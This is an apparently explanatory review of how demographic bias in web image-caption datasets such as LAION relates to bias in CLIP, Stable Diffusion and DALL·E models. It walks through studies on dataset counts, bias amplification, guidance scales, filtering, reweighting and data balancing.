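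### What the captions say about each group

The counts above measure underrepresentation. To study association bias, Girrbach and colleagues took 63 words related to crime, such as "thief" and "felony", and looked at who appeared in images whose captions contained them. For each group, they calculated how far its share of these images was above or below its usual share:

| Group | Change from usual share |
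|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

An increase of 206 percent means that Middle Eastern people appeared with crime words about three times as often as expected from their overall numbers. The captions didn't necessarily call them criminals. The list also includes "arrest", "suspect", "warrant" and "battery", so a matching image might show a police officer, a victim or someone holding a car battery. But a model that learns which words occur with which people can pick up the association in any of these cases.

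The racial pattern differs from the one in OpenAI's labeling test, in which CLIP gave crime-related labels to white faces most often, but OpenAI's model was trained on different data. Both results link crime more strongly to men than to women.

Captions also differ in tone. Among captions that weren't neutral, 33 percent were negative for images of men and 21 percent for images of women. Images of Middle Eastern people had the highest share of negative captions, at 40 percent.

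Women's captions were more positive on average, but many of them were sexual. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, audited LAION-400M with a search tool based on CLIP and found that even harmless queries such as "Latina" and "aunty" returned pornographic images. Since CLIP might have caused these results, they also searched the captions directly. Of the 37,769 captions containing "Latina", 28 percent had a term such as "porn", "sex" or "hot" in their text or web address. The share was 34 percent for "Desi", a word for people of South Asian origin, and 16 percent for "nun".

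The method was crude. If it matched parts of words, it would have counted "hot" in every address containing "photo" or "hotel", making the percentages too high. But if the pattern is real, adding more images of Latina women from the same websites would not reduce the bias, because the new images would come with the same kinds of captions.

Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, tested whether a larger dataset would contain a smaller share of hateful captions. They ran a hate-speech classifier on 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from the English part of LAION-5B. It flagged 0.298 percent of captions in the smaller dataset and 0.344 percent in the larger one. The difference is small but very unlikely to be due to chance. One possible reason is that LAION used a looser CLIP filter for the larger dataset.

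Girrbach and colleagues applied the same classifier to all of LAION-400M and found more hateful text in captions for images of women than for images of men. Part of this gap comes from the classifier itself, which its developers trained to detect hatred of women and immigrants. Many of the highest scores were for sexual content. This fits OpenAI's hypothesis that its filter for sexual images removed more images of women than of men from DALL·E 2's training data, though LAION-400M is a different dataset.

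The images also show men and women differently. In PHASE, 42.8 percent of women and 21 percent of men were posing, while 5.1 percent of women and 26.9 percent of men were playing sports. In LAION-5B, angry faces were disproportionately male and happy ones disproportionately female.

### Testing whether the counts predict the models

Girrbach and colleagues compared the training data with the models across more than 2,000 social categories, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner". Most came from a study of gender bias in online images, and 356 came from the So-B-IT word list. They included only words that appeared in at least 100 captions.

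For every category, they took the images whose captions contained the word and kept those that showed only men or only women. The category's dataset bias was the share of these images that showed women. If 150 of 1,000 such images for "sailor" showed women, the dataset bias for "sailor" would be 15 percent.

Researchers measured bias in CLIP models trained on LAION-400M as the difference in association score between images of women and images of men. To check whether the choice of images mattered, they used three sets: faces from CausalFaces, people from PHASE, and people from LAION-400M itself.

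They generated 100 images per category with Stable Diffusion 1.1 and another 100 with version 1.4, for a total of 742,000. The prompt was "A picture of a" followed by the category. They kept only images of one person whom InternVL3 labeled as male or female, and made up to 500 attempts per category to get enough. They measured the generator's bias as the share of women in these images.

The researchers then plotted each model's bias against the dataset bias and fitted a straight line. They measured the fit with R², also called the variance explained:

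R² = 1 − Σ (y − ŷ)² / Σ (y − ȳ)²

Here y is the model's bias for one category, ŷ is the value the line predicts, and ȳ is the average over all categories. R² is 1 if every category lies on the line, and 0 if the line predicts no better than the average. For a straight line with one predictor, R² equals the square of the correlation.

For a standard CLIP model, R² was 0.71 with the images from LAION-400M, and 0.57 and 0.64 with the other two sets. The pattern was similar across 12 CLIP models. R² was 0.64 for Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 0.63 for version 1.4. The fit was worse for the So-B-IT words, possibly because many are adjectives that also appear in captions about things other than people.

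Shared labeling errors could have raised these figures. InternVL3 labeled the generated images and also helped train the classifier that labeled the dataset. If both tend to label people in suits as men, the dataset and the generated images will seem to agree more than they do. This effect is probably small, because the classifier never confused men with women in the 648 images that people checked.

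#### Where the straight line fails

Curves fit slightly better than straight lines, raising R² by one to three percentage points. In CLIP, categories that appear almost entirely with men are more male-biased than the line predicts. A perfectly trained CLIP would show the same bend, so the bend alone doesn't show that CLIP amplifies the bias in its data. The bend occurs because a perfectly trained CLIP's scores depend on the logarithm of the odds that an image of the category shows a man. Increasing the share of men from 50 to 60 percent widens the gap between men's and women's scores by 0.41, while an increase from 85 to 95 percent widens it by 1.21.

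Categories that appear about equally often with men and women tend to be closer to men in CLIP, which is harder to reconcile with the theory. Because men are more common in the dataset overall, the ideal scores for these categories would lean slightly toward women. CLIP's general tendency to treat men as the default person may explain the difference.

Girrbach and colleagues suspect that the relationship for Stable Diffusion is S-shaped, meaning that the generator exaggerates moderate imbalances in the data toward all men or all women. But many categories that appear mostly with women in the data still produced mostly images of men, so exaggeration can't be the only effect.

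### What "60 to 70 percent" means

Girrbach and colleagues report that a line fitted to the counts predicts 60 to 70 percent of gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion. That percentage refers to variation between categories, not to how skewed the output is. If "nurse" produces many more women than "plumber", the counts predict much of that difference.

An invented example with five occupations shows why. The table gives the percentage of women in the data and in the output of three generators:

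| Occupation | Data | Generator A | Generator B | Generator C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 15 | 10 |
| 2 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 4 | 60 | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| 5 | 70 | 70 | 35 | 90 |

R² can be high whether a generator amplifies the imbalances in its training data a lot or not at all. Suppose one generator reproduces the share of women in its data, a second halves that share, and a third doubles every departure from an even split. R² is 1 for all three, because a straight line predicts each generator's output perfectly from its data.

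The comparison with labor statistics showed that a generator can have a correlation of 0.87 with its baseline even if it draws only the majority gender for each occupation. That is an R² of 0.75, higher than Stable Diffusion's.

Predictions from a line with an R² of 0.64 can also be far off. Their typical error is 0.6 times the standard deviation across categories, since √(1 − 0.64) = 0.6. If the share of women in the generated images had a standard deviation of 30 points across categories, the prediction for a category would typically be off by about 18 points.

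R² also depends on the choice of categories. Words gendered by definition, such as "princess", will raise it because both the data and the model associate them with women. The correlation was low among 59 crime words because nearly all of them leaned toward men in both the data and CLIP, which left little variation for the counts to predict.

#### Why it isn't a causal share

The study examined existing data and models and did not retrain the models on changed data, so it does not show that balancing men and women in every category would remove 60 to 70 percent of the bias. Other features of the images and captions may vary with the gender counts and cause part of that bias.

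The causal link is especially uncertain for Stable Diffusion, because neither version was trained on LAION-400M. According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, written by the model's developers, version 1.1 was trained on the English part of LAION-5B and then on 170 million high-resolution images. Version 1.4 builds on 1.1, with further training on images that an automatic system had rated as attractive, so the R² for 1.4 does not independently confirm the result for 1.1.

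According to the model card, the developers also did not retrain the CLIP text encoder, which Radford and colleagues had trained on OpenAI's private dataset. So the LAION-400M counts don't describe the images used to train the diffusion model or the captions used to train its text encoder. They can still predict the output if all three datasets contain similar patterns. This is plausible because Girrbach and colleagues found a similar mix of people in CC12M, another web dataset. But the result can't show whether Stable Diffusion's bias came from its own training images or from OpenAI's text encoder.

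The case for a causal link is stronger for the CLIP models trained on LAION-400M, because the counts describe their training data. The result is still only weak evidence on whether contrastive training makes bias worse. The R² values for CLIP and Stable Diffusion are similar, even though CLIP has a contrastive loss and Stable Diffusion's image model does not. But R² doesn't measure the strength of a bias, so the two kinds of training could still affect it differently.

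#### The remaining 30 to 40 percent

Girrbach and colleagues attribute the unexplained part to amplification, nonlinear effects and indirect associations, so it isn't a measure of what the models add. An indirect association can arise when "executive" often appears near "chairman" in captions and "chairman" mostly appears with men, so the model may link "executive" with men more strongly than the images captioned "executive" would suggest.

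Some of the unexplained variance must also come from errors in the counts. A caption containing "sailor" may be about the cartoon character Sailor Moon. A word that appears in 100 captions might have only 25 images that show just men or just women, and an estimate of a true 50 percent share from so few images has a standard error of 10 percentage points. These errors lower R² even if the model reproduces the shares in its training data exactly.

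The same analysis for race was inconclusive because too few captions paired the categories with people who weren't white. The finding of 60 to 70 percent therefore applies only to gender.

### Why unequal numbers can't explain all-male CEOs

The data contains 42 men for every 35 women. If web pages used the word "CEO" without regard to gender, about 45 percent of the people captioned "CEO" would be women. A generator that matched its data would draw women at the same rate, but DALL·E 2 drew almost no women as CEOs.

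If a generator draws 95 men and 5 women, the odds of a man are 19 to 1. In LAION-400M as a whole, they are 1.2 to 1, so the way captions use the word, the training of CLIP, or the generator would have to multiply the odds by about 16. Even if 70 percent of the people in the data were men, which is close to DeepFace's estimate, the odds would have to increase about eightfold.

A shortage of women in the dataset would also affect every occupation in the same direction, so it could not explain why the same generators draw nurses and flight attendants mostly as women. The counts by Girrbach and colleagues predict association bias. The overall share of women in the dataset is the same for every category, so it cannot account for any of the variance that those counts explain.

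Underrepresentation could instead lower the share of women in every category, as in the output of generator B. This might partly explain why Stable Diffusion draws men for many categories in which the data has more women. Another possible cause is that captions mention gender more often for women than for men, so a fair test has to match the captions to the prompts.

For race, low numbers may matter more. Luccioni and colleagues found very few Black people in DALL·E 2's images of every group of occupations. A low share of Black people in the training data could explain this, but so could a general default toward white people in CLIP or the prior. The crime words show that LAION-400M also contains strong racial associations, so a generator trained on such data could both show too few Black people and reproduce those associations.

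## Whether generators exaggerate the bias in their data

To find out whether a generator amplifies a skew, researchers compare its images of an occupation with the training images for the same occupation. Let T be the percentage of women in the training images and G the percentage in the generated ones. The amplification is the generated share's distance from an even split, minus the training share's distance:

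A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

If women appear in 15 percent of the training images for "CEO" and 2.6 percent of the generated ones, A is 47.4 − 35, or 12.4 points. A negative value means the generator is more balanced than its data. The formula ignores direction, so an occupation that goes from 40 to 90 percent women scores +30, although the generator reversed the skew instead of exaggerating it.

### How captions change the result

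Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, applied this formula to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5. They wrote four prompts for each of 62 occupations and generated 500 images per prompt. For the training share, they sampled 500 image-caption pairs per occupation from the English part of LAION-5B, choosing captions that contained the occupation's name. At first, Stable Diffusion 1.4 seemed to amplify bias by 12.57 points on average.

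But on average, 59.5 percent of the captions revealed a person's gender through a word, a pronoun or a first name, while the prompts never did. Captions also revealed gender more often when it was unexpected. They did so for 68 percent of the female mechanics but only 30 percent of the male ones. Women made up 17.6 percent of all the mechanics, so at those rates they would be only about 9 percent of the mechanics whose captions don't reveal gender.

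The paper uses engineers to illustrate the problem. Women appear in 40 percent of the images whose captions state a gender and 10 percent of those whose captions don't. If the two groups are equally large, women make up 25 percent overall. A generator that draws 10 percent women then amplifies the bias by 15 points compared with all the images, but by zero compared with those whose captions, like the prompt, don't state a gender.

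Seshadri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison without the captions that stated gender. Separately, they replaced the random sample with the 500 captions closest to each prompt, as measured by a language model's text embeddings. This also brought the meanings closer together. Random captions for "president" included heads of companies and clubs, whereas Stable Diffusion drew heads of state, and so did most of the images with the closest captions. The table shows the amplification in percentage points:

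| Training captions | "face of" | "portrait" | "smiling" | "at work" | Average, version 1.4 | Average, version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 10.24 | 17.57 | 10.77 | 11.68 | 12.57 | 12.07 |
| No stated gender | 6.49 | 13.58 | 7.09 | 7.49 | 8.66 | 7.97 |
| Closest to the prompt | 3.59 | 12.62 | 5.58 | 5.27 | 6.76 | 6.01 |
| Both | 1.11 | 8.72 | 3.06 | 4.05 | 4.35 | 3.59 |

(The columns for single prompts are for version 1.4. The four values in the last row average 4.24, slightly less than the published 4.35.)

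About two thirds of the apparent amplification disappeared. With both corrections, the amplification was no longer statistically significant for the "face of" and "smiling" prompts, but it remained significant for the other two.

In a final test, the researchers generated ten images from each training caption. Amplification fell to 0.68 points, or 2.05 points for captions that didn't state a gender. Both values are small but significantly above zero. The test was easy because the captions gave so much information. When a caption stated the gender, the images matched it 98 percent of the time, and the other captions often described clothing or activities that hinted at it. The result shows that Stable Diffusion can follow its data closely when prompts are as detailed as its training captions, though most people who ask for "an engineer" give much less detail.

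The correction also works less well for some occupations than it does on average. Women were 20.6 percent of the engineers in the actual sample, but between 0 and 2.6 percent of those Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated, depending on the prompt. Even if the right comparison is 10 percent, the generated share was at least 7 points too low. Averages can also hide errors in both directions. Women were 29 percent of the attorneys in the data, but 9 percent of those generated with the "portrait" prompt and 65 percent with "at work".

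A 2026 survey by Smith and colleagues still uses the uncorrected comparison, giving the engineer figures of 25 and 10 percent as its example of amplification without mentioning the difference in captions.

### Reversed occupations and CLIP's labels

Seshadri and colleagues left out occupations whose skew changed direction between the data and the images. Five reversed with every prompt in both versions: assistant, author, dentist, painter and supervisor. In the published figures for the "face of" prompt in version 1.4, 14 of the 62 occupations reversed. Including them would barely change the average amplification (10.8 points instead of 10.2), because the formula ignores direction. But in those 14 occupations, the generated share of women differed from the training share by 30 points on average, which neither exaggeration nor faithful copying explains. Surgeons went from 30 to 83 percent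 women, and supervisors from 65 to 18 percent.

The study used CLIP to label gender in the training images and the generated ones, keeping only images with a single face and a label to which CLIP assigned a probability of at least 90 percent. Seven people checked 200 images, and CLIP's labels matched the majority's on 98 percent of them. If the remaining errors affected men and women equally, they would shrink the measured amplification by only about 4 percent of its value. Errors that differed between the two sets of images would be more serious.

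Seshadri and colleagues also could not tell how much of the remaining amplification came from Stable Diffusion's CLIP text encoder.

### How guidance narrows the output

Classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the difference between a prediction with the prompt and one without it, could amplify a skew even if the trained model matched its data exactly. In theory, a guidance scale of g makes the model sample images in proportion to P(x) · P(y | x)ᵍ, where x is the image and y the prompt. If gender is the only thing that matters about an image, the odds of drawing a woman become:

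odds at scale g = odds among all people × (odds in the occupation / odds among all people)ᵍ

The table shows the resulting percentage of women if 45 percent of all people in the data are women, roughly as in LAION-400M:

| Women in the occupation's training images | g = 1 | g = 2 | g = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15% | 4% | 1% |
| 45% | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| 50% | 50% | 55% | 60% |
| 89% | 89% | 99% | 99.9% |

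Guidance therefore amplifies association bias but does not change underrepresentation. The logarithm of the ratio in brackets is also the gap between women's and men's scores in an ideally trained CLIP. The two methods depend on the same feature of the data, but guidance doesn't need a contrastive loss. Real samplers follow this formula only approximately.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, separate the effect of guidance from that of the model:

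total bias = (share at scale g − share at a reference scale) + (share at the reference scale − target share)

The first bracket is the guidance bias, and the second is the model bias. In FLUX.2, the majority group's share grew as the guidance scale rose. FLUX.2 has no CLIP text encoder, so this kind of amplification doesn't depend on CLIP. A version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that other researchers had tuned for balance also drifted from its target when the scale changed. Kim and colleagues found less amplification when the predictions with and without the prompt had similar gender ratios, as the formula implies. To correct the amplification, they shift the embedding of the empty prompt until the ratio stays nearly constant across scales.

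Other settings also affect whether a generator exaggerates bias. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, trained small diffusion models on images with a known bias, such as faces in which nearly all the young people were women and nearly all the old people were men. With low guidance and few steps, the output was less biased than the data, and with high guidance it was more biased. They also asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for a portrait of a lawyer and changed only the number of denoising steps. With more steps, the share of men rose from 94.9 to 98.7 percent, and the share of women fell to about a quarter of what it had been. The same trained model can appear to reduce or amplify bias depending on its settings, so an audit that doesn't report them is hard to interpret. Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in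 Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, propose judging a generator by its largest gap over a range of guidance scales, and they train a model to estimate that gap with less computation, without generating every image.

Optimizing images for a high score from another model can add further bias. In *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026), researchers did this with CLIP and with two models of human preferences, ImageReward and HPS. Starting points that had produced people who weren't white often produced white-looking people after optimization, although the prompts didn't mention race.

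#### Guidance in DALL·E 2

OpenAI's published evidence suggests that DALL·E 2 loses less variety to guidance than its predecessor GLIDE. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* reports that when GLIDE's guidance scale was lowered to 2, its images were about as realistic as DALL·E 2's and matched their captions about as well, but were still less diverse. Raters judged diversity in general and did not count the demographic groups shown.

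The tests also varied the decoder's guidance while keeping the prior's fixed. If the prior's embedding already determines whether the CEO is a man, guiding the decoder will change little, and any narrowing will happen in the prior. The paper reports that guiding the prior hurt results in a test of aesthetic quality, but not how it affected images of people. Decoder guidance is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of DALL·E 2's skew, but the effect of guiding the prior is unknown.

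### Amplification without prompts or guidance

General diversity can rise while the balance between groups gets worse. Hakemi, Hassan and colleagues (2025), in *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias*, trained diffusion models on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which 58.3 percent of the people are women. The models had no prompts, so they simply generated faces. Each had between two and six encoding blocks, the stages that compress an image into a more abstract representation:

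| Encoding blocks | Women among 10,000 generated faces |
|---|---|
| 2 | 59.7% |
| 2, with about as many parameters as the 6-block model | 59.2% |
| 3 | 60.8% |
| 4 | 62.8% |
| 5 | 69.6% |
| 6 | 71.2% |

The deepest model amplified the imbalance by 12.8 points, even though its images were more varied by a standard measure of visual diversity. The researchers attribute the amplification to depth rather than size because the large two-block model stayed close to the imbalance in the data. They found the same pattern with unequal numbers of handwritten sixes and nines.

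Their explanation is that a deeper model blends more training examples into each image, which tends to favor the majority. As a rough illustration, if every generated face took the gender of the majority among nine randomly chosen training faces, a training set with 58.3 percent women would produce 70 percent women. Actual models don't pick examples at random or count votes, so the agreement with the deepest model is only suggestive.

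Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, found much less amplification on the same photographs. They used one classifier to label both real and generated faces so that its errors would largely cancel out. For clear-cut attributes, including "male", the share of faces with the attribute differed between the data and their large diffusion model's images by 0.71 percentage points on average. For attributes that are a matter of degree, such as "young" and "smiling", the average difference was at least 3.25 points. Many faces are close to the classifier's cutoff for these attributes, so a slight change in the images changes many of the labels.

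The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because Zhang and colleagues changed the width of their models, and the narrower one shifted more, whereas Hakemi and colleagues changed the depth. Together they suggest that diffusion training can reproduce a gender ratio closely, but not with every architecture. Neither study measured gender ratios in models trained with captions, so they don't show how much depth contributes to the skew in Stable Diffusion or DALL·E 2.

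### Training on generated images

If generated images end up in the next model's training data, a small amplification could build up over time. Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024) simulated one round of this in *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?* They took 2.8 million images from Google's Conceptual Captions and generated a new image from each caption with Stable Diffusion 1.5. They replaced 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent of the original images with generated ones and trained three OpenCLIP models on each mixture.

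As the share of generated images rose, how well CLIP matched captions to images differed less between men and women but more between age groups. The difference between lighter and darker skin stayed about the same. In half of the tests, bias rose and fell without a clear trend.

Chen and colleagues also trained two captioning models on MSCOCO, replacing its images in the same way. They measured how much better a classifier could guess a person's skin tone from the models' captions than from human ones, after hiding words that named skin tone. This score rose from 1.1 to 3.1 for one model when all the images were generated, but for the other it was 2.2 with either all original or all generated images. Gender bias showed no consistent trend in either model.

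The researchers suggest that the original datasets may already have been about as biased as Stable Diffusion's output. The generated faces were often blurred, which could have made gender and age harder to learn. Better generators would remove this accidental benefit. The largest dataset they used was roughly 1/130 the size of CLIP's.

The design of the simulation may affect the result even more. Chen and colleagues generated images from existing captions, and Seshadri and colleagues found almost no amplification under that condition. People who post generated images online may have used much shorter prompts. Suppose 15 percent of the images captioned "CEO" show women, and a fifth of those captioned images are replaced with generated ones, of which 3 percent show women. The share of women would fall to 12.6 percent after one round, and a model trained on the new set of images would start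 from that lower figure.

Bias can also build up without retraining. *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) examines a loop in which one model describes an image, another generates a new image from the description, and the process repeats. The people in the images shifted toward younger and female appearances, so repeated generation doesn't always favor men.

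## What happens to the bias when the training data is changed

The make-up of a dataset can predict a model's bias without causing it, so a stronger test is to change the data, retrain the same kind of model, and see whether the bias changes. The test closest to DALL·E 2 is OpenAI's experiment with GLIDE. Other researchers have mostly retrained CLIP or compared CLIP models trained on different datasets, so their results apply to DALL·E 2 only through its CLIP component.

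### Removing images

OpenAI trained its two copies of GLIDE with the same settings, so only the data differed. For "a ceo", filtering out sexual and violent pictures turned a majority of men into almost only men, while cutting "woman" in the captions by 14 percent and "man" by 6 percent. If the two words had been equally common before, women's share afterward would be:

0.86 / (0.86 + 0.94) = 47.8%

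If women had been 40 percent of the people captioned as CEOs, the same cuts would have left 38 percent. A drop of about 2 percentage points can't explain the switch to almost only men.

The filters may have removed female CEOs at a much higher rate than women in general, but it is hard to believe that this alone brought women from 40 to 5 percent of CEOs. If the filters removed 6 percent of the pictures of male CEOs, they would have had to remove 93 percent of those of female CEOs, and few pictures of executives are likely to look forbidden. The filters did make many mistakes, because OpenAI set them to catch as many forbidden pictures as possible. They removed about 5 percent of the dataset, and most of those pictures didn't violate OpenAI's policy. OpenAI also suspected that the filters might be biased, for instance because of how it had defined the forbidden categories.

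Classifier-free guidance could have amplified a smaller change caused by the filters. *GLIDE* (2021) reports this effect in a public version of its model, also trained on filtered data, which tended to draw church-like buildings for "a religious place" and did so more strongly with guidance. In theory, guidance exaggerates only how pictures of an occupation differ from pictures of people in general, so it would amplify the filters' effect if they removed female CEOs in particular, but not if they removed women evenly from all kinds of pictures.

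The table shows this for an invented dataset in which women are 45 percent of all people and 40 percent of CEOs before filtering. The guidance scale is 3, and the filters remove 14 percent of women and 6 percent of men overall:

| Effect of the filters on CEOs | Women among CEOs in the data | Women among CEOs drawn |
|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 40% | 31% |
| Same cuts as for everyone else | 38% | 29% |
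| Half of the women removed, 6% of the men | 26% | 7% |

Selective filtering and guidance together could therefore produce roughly what OpenAI saw, but OpenAI hasn't published the data needed to check this. Chance may also have contributed, since OpenAI reported on only one model per dataset and gave no image counts.

Removing training data also did not eliminate bias in the public version of GLIDE. The model still generated different toys for boys and for girls, so associations with gender can remain in pictures of objects. In some cases, its bias toward Western subjects was stronger than that of an existing public model.

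### Reweighting the images that remain

OpenAI then tried to undo the effect of its filters without putting the forbidden pictures back. It trained a classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, using equal numbers from each. Every image in the filtered dataset received a weight:

weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

If the classifier gives an image a 0.8 probability of coming from the unfiltered dataset, the image's weight is 0.8/0.2, or 4. Images like it make up four times as large a share of the unfiltered data as of the filtered data, so the model should learn from this one as if it appeared four times.

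OpenAI illustrates the idea with a dataset of half cats and half dogs, from which a filter removes 50 percent of the cats and 75 percent of the dogs. Two thirds of the remaining pictures show cats. The formula gives each dog picture a weight of 1.5 and each cat picture a weight of 0.75, which restores the even balance.

The classifier has to be fairly weak for the reweighting to work. A perfect one would recognize exactly which images passed the filters and give them all the same weight, leaving the bias unchanged. OpenAI therefore used a linear classifier on top of a small CLIP model, which could learn broad categories of images but not the filters' exact rule.

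OpenAI continued training the filtered GLIDE with these weights, and its output became much more like the unfiltered copy's on the examples that had revealed the problem. In the weighted captions, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" each differed from the unfiltered data by only 1 percent, one higher and one lower. It is unclear which one rose, because OpenAI's post lists the two words in an order that conflicts with its earlier figures. If the two words started with equal shares, the share for "woman" would stay within half a point of 50 percent in either case.

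The skew grew when OpenAI filtered the training data and shrank when it reweighted them, which is good evidence that the data caused the change. GLIDE can learn from captions without CLIP embeddings, so this kind of effect probably doesn't depend on contrastive training. But reweighting only returned the bias toward men to its level before filtering, and OpenAI said it was not addressing that original bias.

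For DALL·E 3, according to its system card, OpenAI loosened the broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexual content. The card says this enlarged the dataset and reduced the model's bias against drawing women, but it gives no measurements. By default, DALL·E 3 drew mostly women, whereas audits found mostly men in DALL·E 2's output. The looser filters may have contributed to this reversal, but OpenAI also changed the captions and the text encoder.

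Loosening the training data filters to keep more pictures of women can also preserve biases in how those pictures show them. An early version of DALL·E 3 sometimes produced suggestive images from harmless prompts, which OpenAI noticed especially with images of women. OpenAI added a classifier that detects such images and has the model generate a new one while steering away from sexual content. OpenAI doesn't attribute the problem to the looser filters, but the case shows why having more pictures of women may not reduce association bias.

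### CLIP filters and deduplication

Filters can change who appears in a dataset even when they don't target sexual or violent content. *Who's in and who's out?* tested the kind of CLIP filtering used for LAION on 12.8 million pairs from DataComp's unfiltered pool. The filter kept the 30 percent with the highest scores. The researchers used Amazon's Rekognition software to label gender and age in about 11,000 images with a single face.

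There were 42.1 percent more images of men than of women before filtering and 63.9 percent more afterward, so women's share of the faces fell from about 41 to 38 percent. The researchers call this exclusion amplification, because the filter was more likely to remove images of the group that was already smaller.

Among people under 20, images of girls and young women passed the filter more often than images of boys and young men, but among older people, images of men passed more often. The filter makes older women rarer in the data that a generator can learn from. This could matter for a prompt like "CEO", since DALL·E 2 drew most of its CEOs as people between 40 and 60.

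The filter also passed captions containing "career", "technology" or "person" more often if they mentioned a man, and captions containing "queen" or "girl" more often if they mentioned a woman. A filter like this can strengthen association bias as well as underrepresentation, because captions that fit CLIP's stereotypes are more likely to count as good matches.

For race, by contrast, images that CLIP grouped with Black faces passed the filter most often, followed by those it grouped with Latino, white and Asian faces. This is some evidence that CLIP filtering doesn't cause the shortage of Black people in generated images. But CLIP supplied both the groups and the filter, so its own errors could affect the comparison. Images with English captions passed 48 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent overall, which would raise their share of the data from 36 to about 57 percent. The filter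 may therefore remove many images of people from countries where English is less common.

The researchers did not train a model on the data before and after filtering, so the effect on generated images is unknown. A drop of 3 percentage points in the share of women is too small to explain a generator that produces almost no images of female CEOs, unless the drop was much larger among pictures of CEOs or the generator amplified it.

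Removing near-duplicates is another common step. OpenAI removed almost a quarter of DALL·E 2's dataset this way to stop the model from reproducing training images. Raters slightly preferred images from a model trained on the smaller dataset, but OpenAI didn't report whether the change affected how those images depicted people.

Slyman, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *FairDeDup*, tested the effect of deduplication on CLIP by training three models. They trained the first on the 375 million image-text pairs from LAION-400M that were still downloadable. They trained the second on half of these pairs, using an ordinary method to remove images with similar content. They trained the third on a different half, selected by their own method. From each set of near-duplicates, this method keeps the image that best matches the group least represented so far, as judged by CLIP's similarity scores between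 images and descriptions of 110 groups.

They then searched a set of faces with prompts such as "A photo of a smart person" and looked at the top 1,000 results. The skew is the logarithm of the most favored group's share of these results divided by its share of all the faces. They also measured how much better each model recognized the occupations and roles of one gender than of the other:

| Measure (0 means no difference) | All data | Ordinary deduplication | FairDeDup |
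|---|---|---|---|
| Gender skew in search | 0.123 | 0.153 | 0.125 |
| Race skew in search | 0.432 | 0.401 | 0.372 |
| Age skew in search | 0.241 | 0.224 | 0.296 |
| Gender gap in recognition, average | 0.104 | 0.113 | 0.109 |
| Gender gap in recognition, largest | 0.303 | 0.346 | 0.298 |

When the model was trained on all the data, the favored gender's share of the results was about 13 percent higher than its share of the faces. Ordinary deduplication raised this to 17 percent, while FairDeDup kept it at 13. But ordinary deduplication slightly reduced race and age skew, and FairDeDup increased age skew.

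This is one of the few experiments in which researchers trained the same CLIP design on controlled versions of one dataset, but it has weaknesses. Slyman and colleagues report only one model per dataset, so they can't tell how much the scores would vary by chance. They also trained each model for 16 passes over its data, so the models trained on the two smaller datasets got only about half as many training steps.

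### Balancing gender and occupation

The most direct way to test association bias is to break the link between gender and occupation in the training data. *CLIP the Bias* (Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) did this with more than 150 CLIP models, most of them trained on a billion image-text pairs from WebLI, a web dataset used at Google.

Their method gives each example a weight q between 0 and 1, which is the probability of keeping it. Let s be 1 if the example shows a woman and 0 if it doesn't, y be 1 if it belongs to a given occupation, and π be the target share of women. The weights must satisfy two conditions for a small tolerance ε:

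| E[ q (s − π) ] | ≤ ε

| E[ q (s − π) y ] | ≤ ε

The first condition brings the overall share of women to the target, which corrects underrepresentation. The second brings the share of women within each occupation to the target, which removes the association between gender and occupation. If 80 of 100 pilots are men and the target is 50 percent, discarding 60 of the men would meet the target. Across the whole dataset, the researchers had to discard only about 10 percent of the examples.

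They compared this balanced dataset with the original and with a third version that also removed the link between gender and "proxies", things such as computers and briefcases that might carry a stereotype indirectly. After balancing, a model could still associate pilots with men because cockpits look like machines and machines appear with men elsewhere in the data.

#### Effects on representation and association

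To measure representation bias, the researchers gave CLIP 8,000 pictures from ImageNet, which mostly shows objects and animals, and compared the probabilities it assigned to "man" and "woman". When a picture contains no person, the two should be equal. Balancing the training data reduced the bias toward "man", and including proxies in the balancing tended to reduce it further. Training on more of the original data did not reduce it.

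To measure association bias, the researchers used photographs of people to compare how strongly CLIP linked each occupation to men and to women. Balancing the data reduced this bias too, but adding proxies gave a worse result than balancing alone. The researchers suggest that the method can't satisfy so many conditions at once, so meeting those for proxies makes it harder to meet those for occupations.

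Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also switched some models from one dataset to the other partway through training. Representation bias depended mostly on the last dataset used, even if it made up only the final 10 percent of training. Association bias changed gradually with the total time spent on balanced data, whether that came first or last. A short round of extra training on balanced images can therefore make a model less likely to default to "man" while leaving most of its occupational stereotypes in place.

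They also trained two SigLIP models, which use a different contrastive loss, on WebLI pairs that had passed a quality filter. They showed each model one man and one woman and asked which had a given occupation. The table gives the difference in how often the model chose each gender, in percentage points, for the most biased occupation:

| Photographs | Original data | Balanced data, with proxies | Reduction |
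|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 | 23% |
| UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 | 12% |
| MIAP | 28.4 | 20.5 | 28% |

For FairFace, the model chose one gender in about 69 percent of the pairs, a difference of 38.8 points. After balancing, it still did so in 65 percent.

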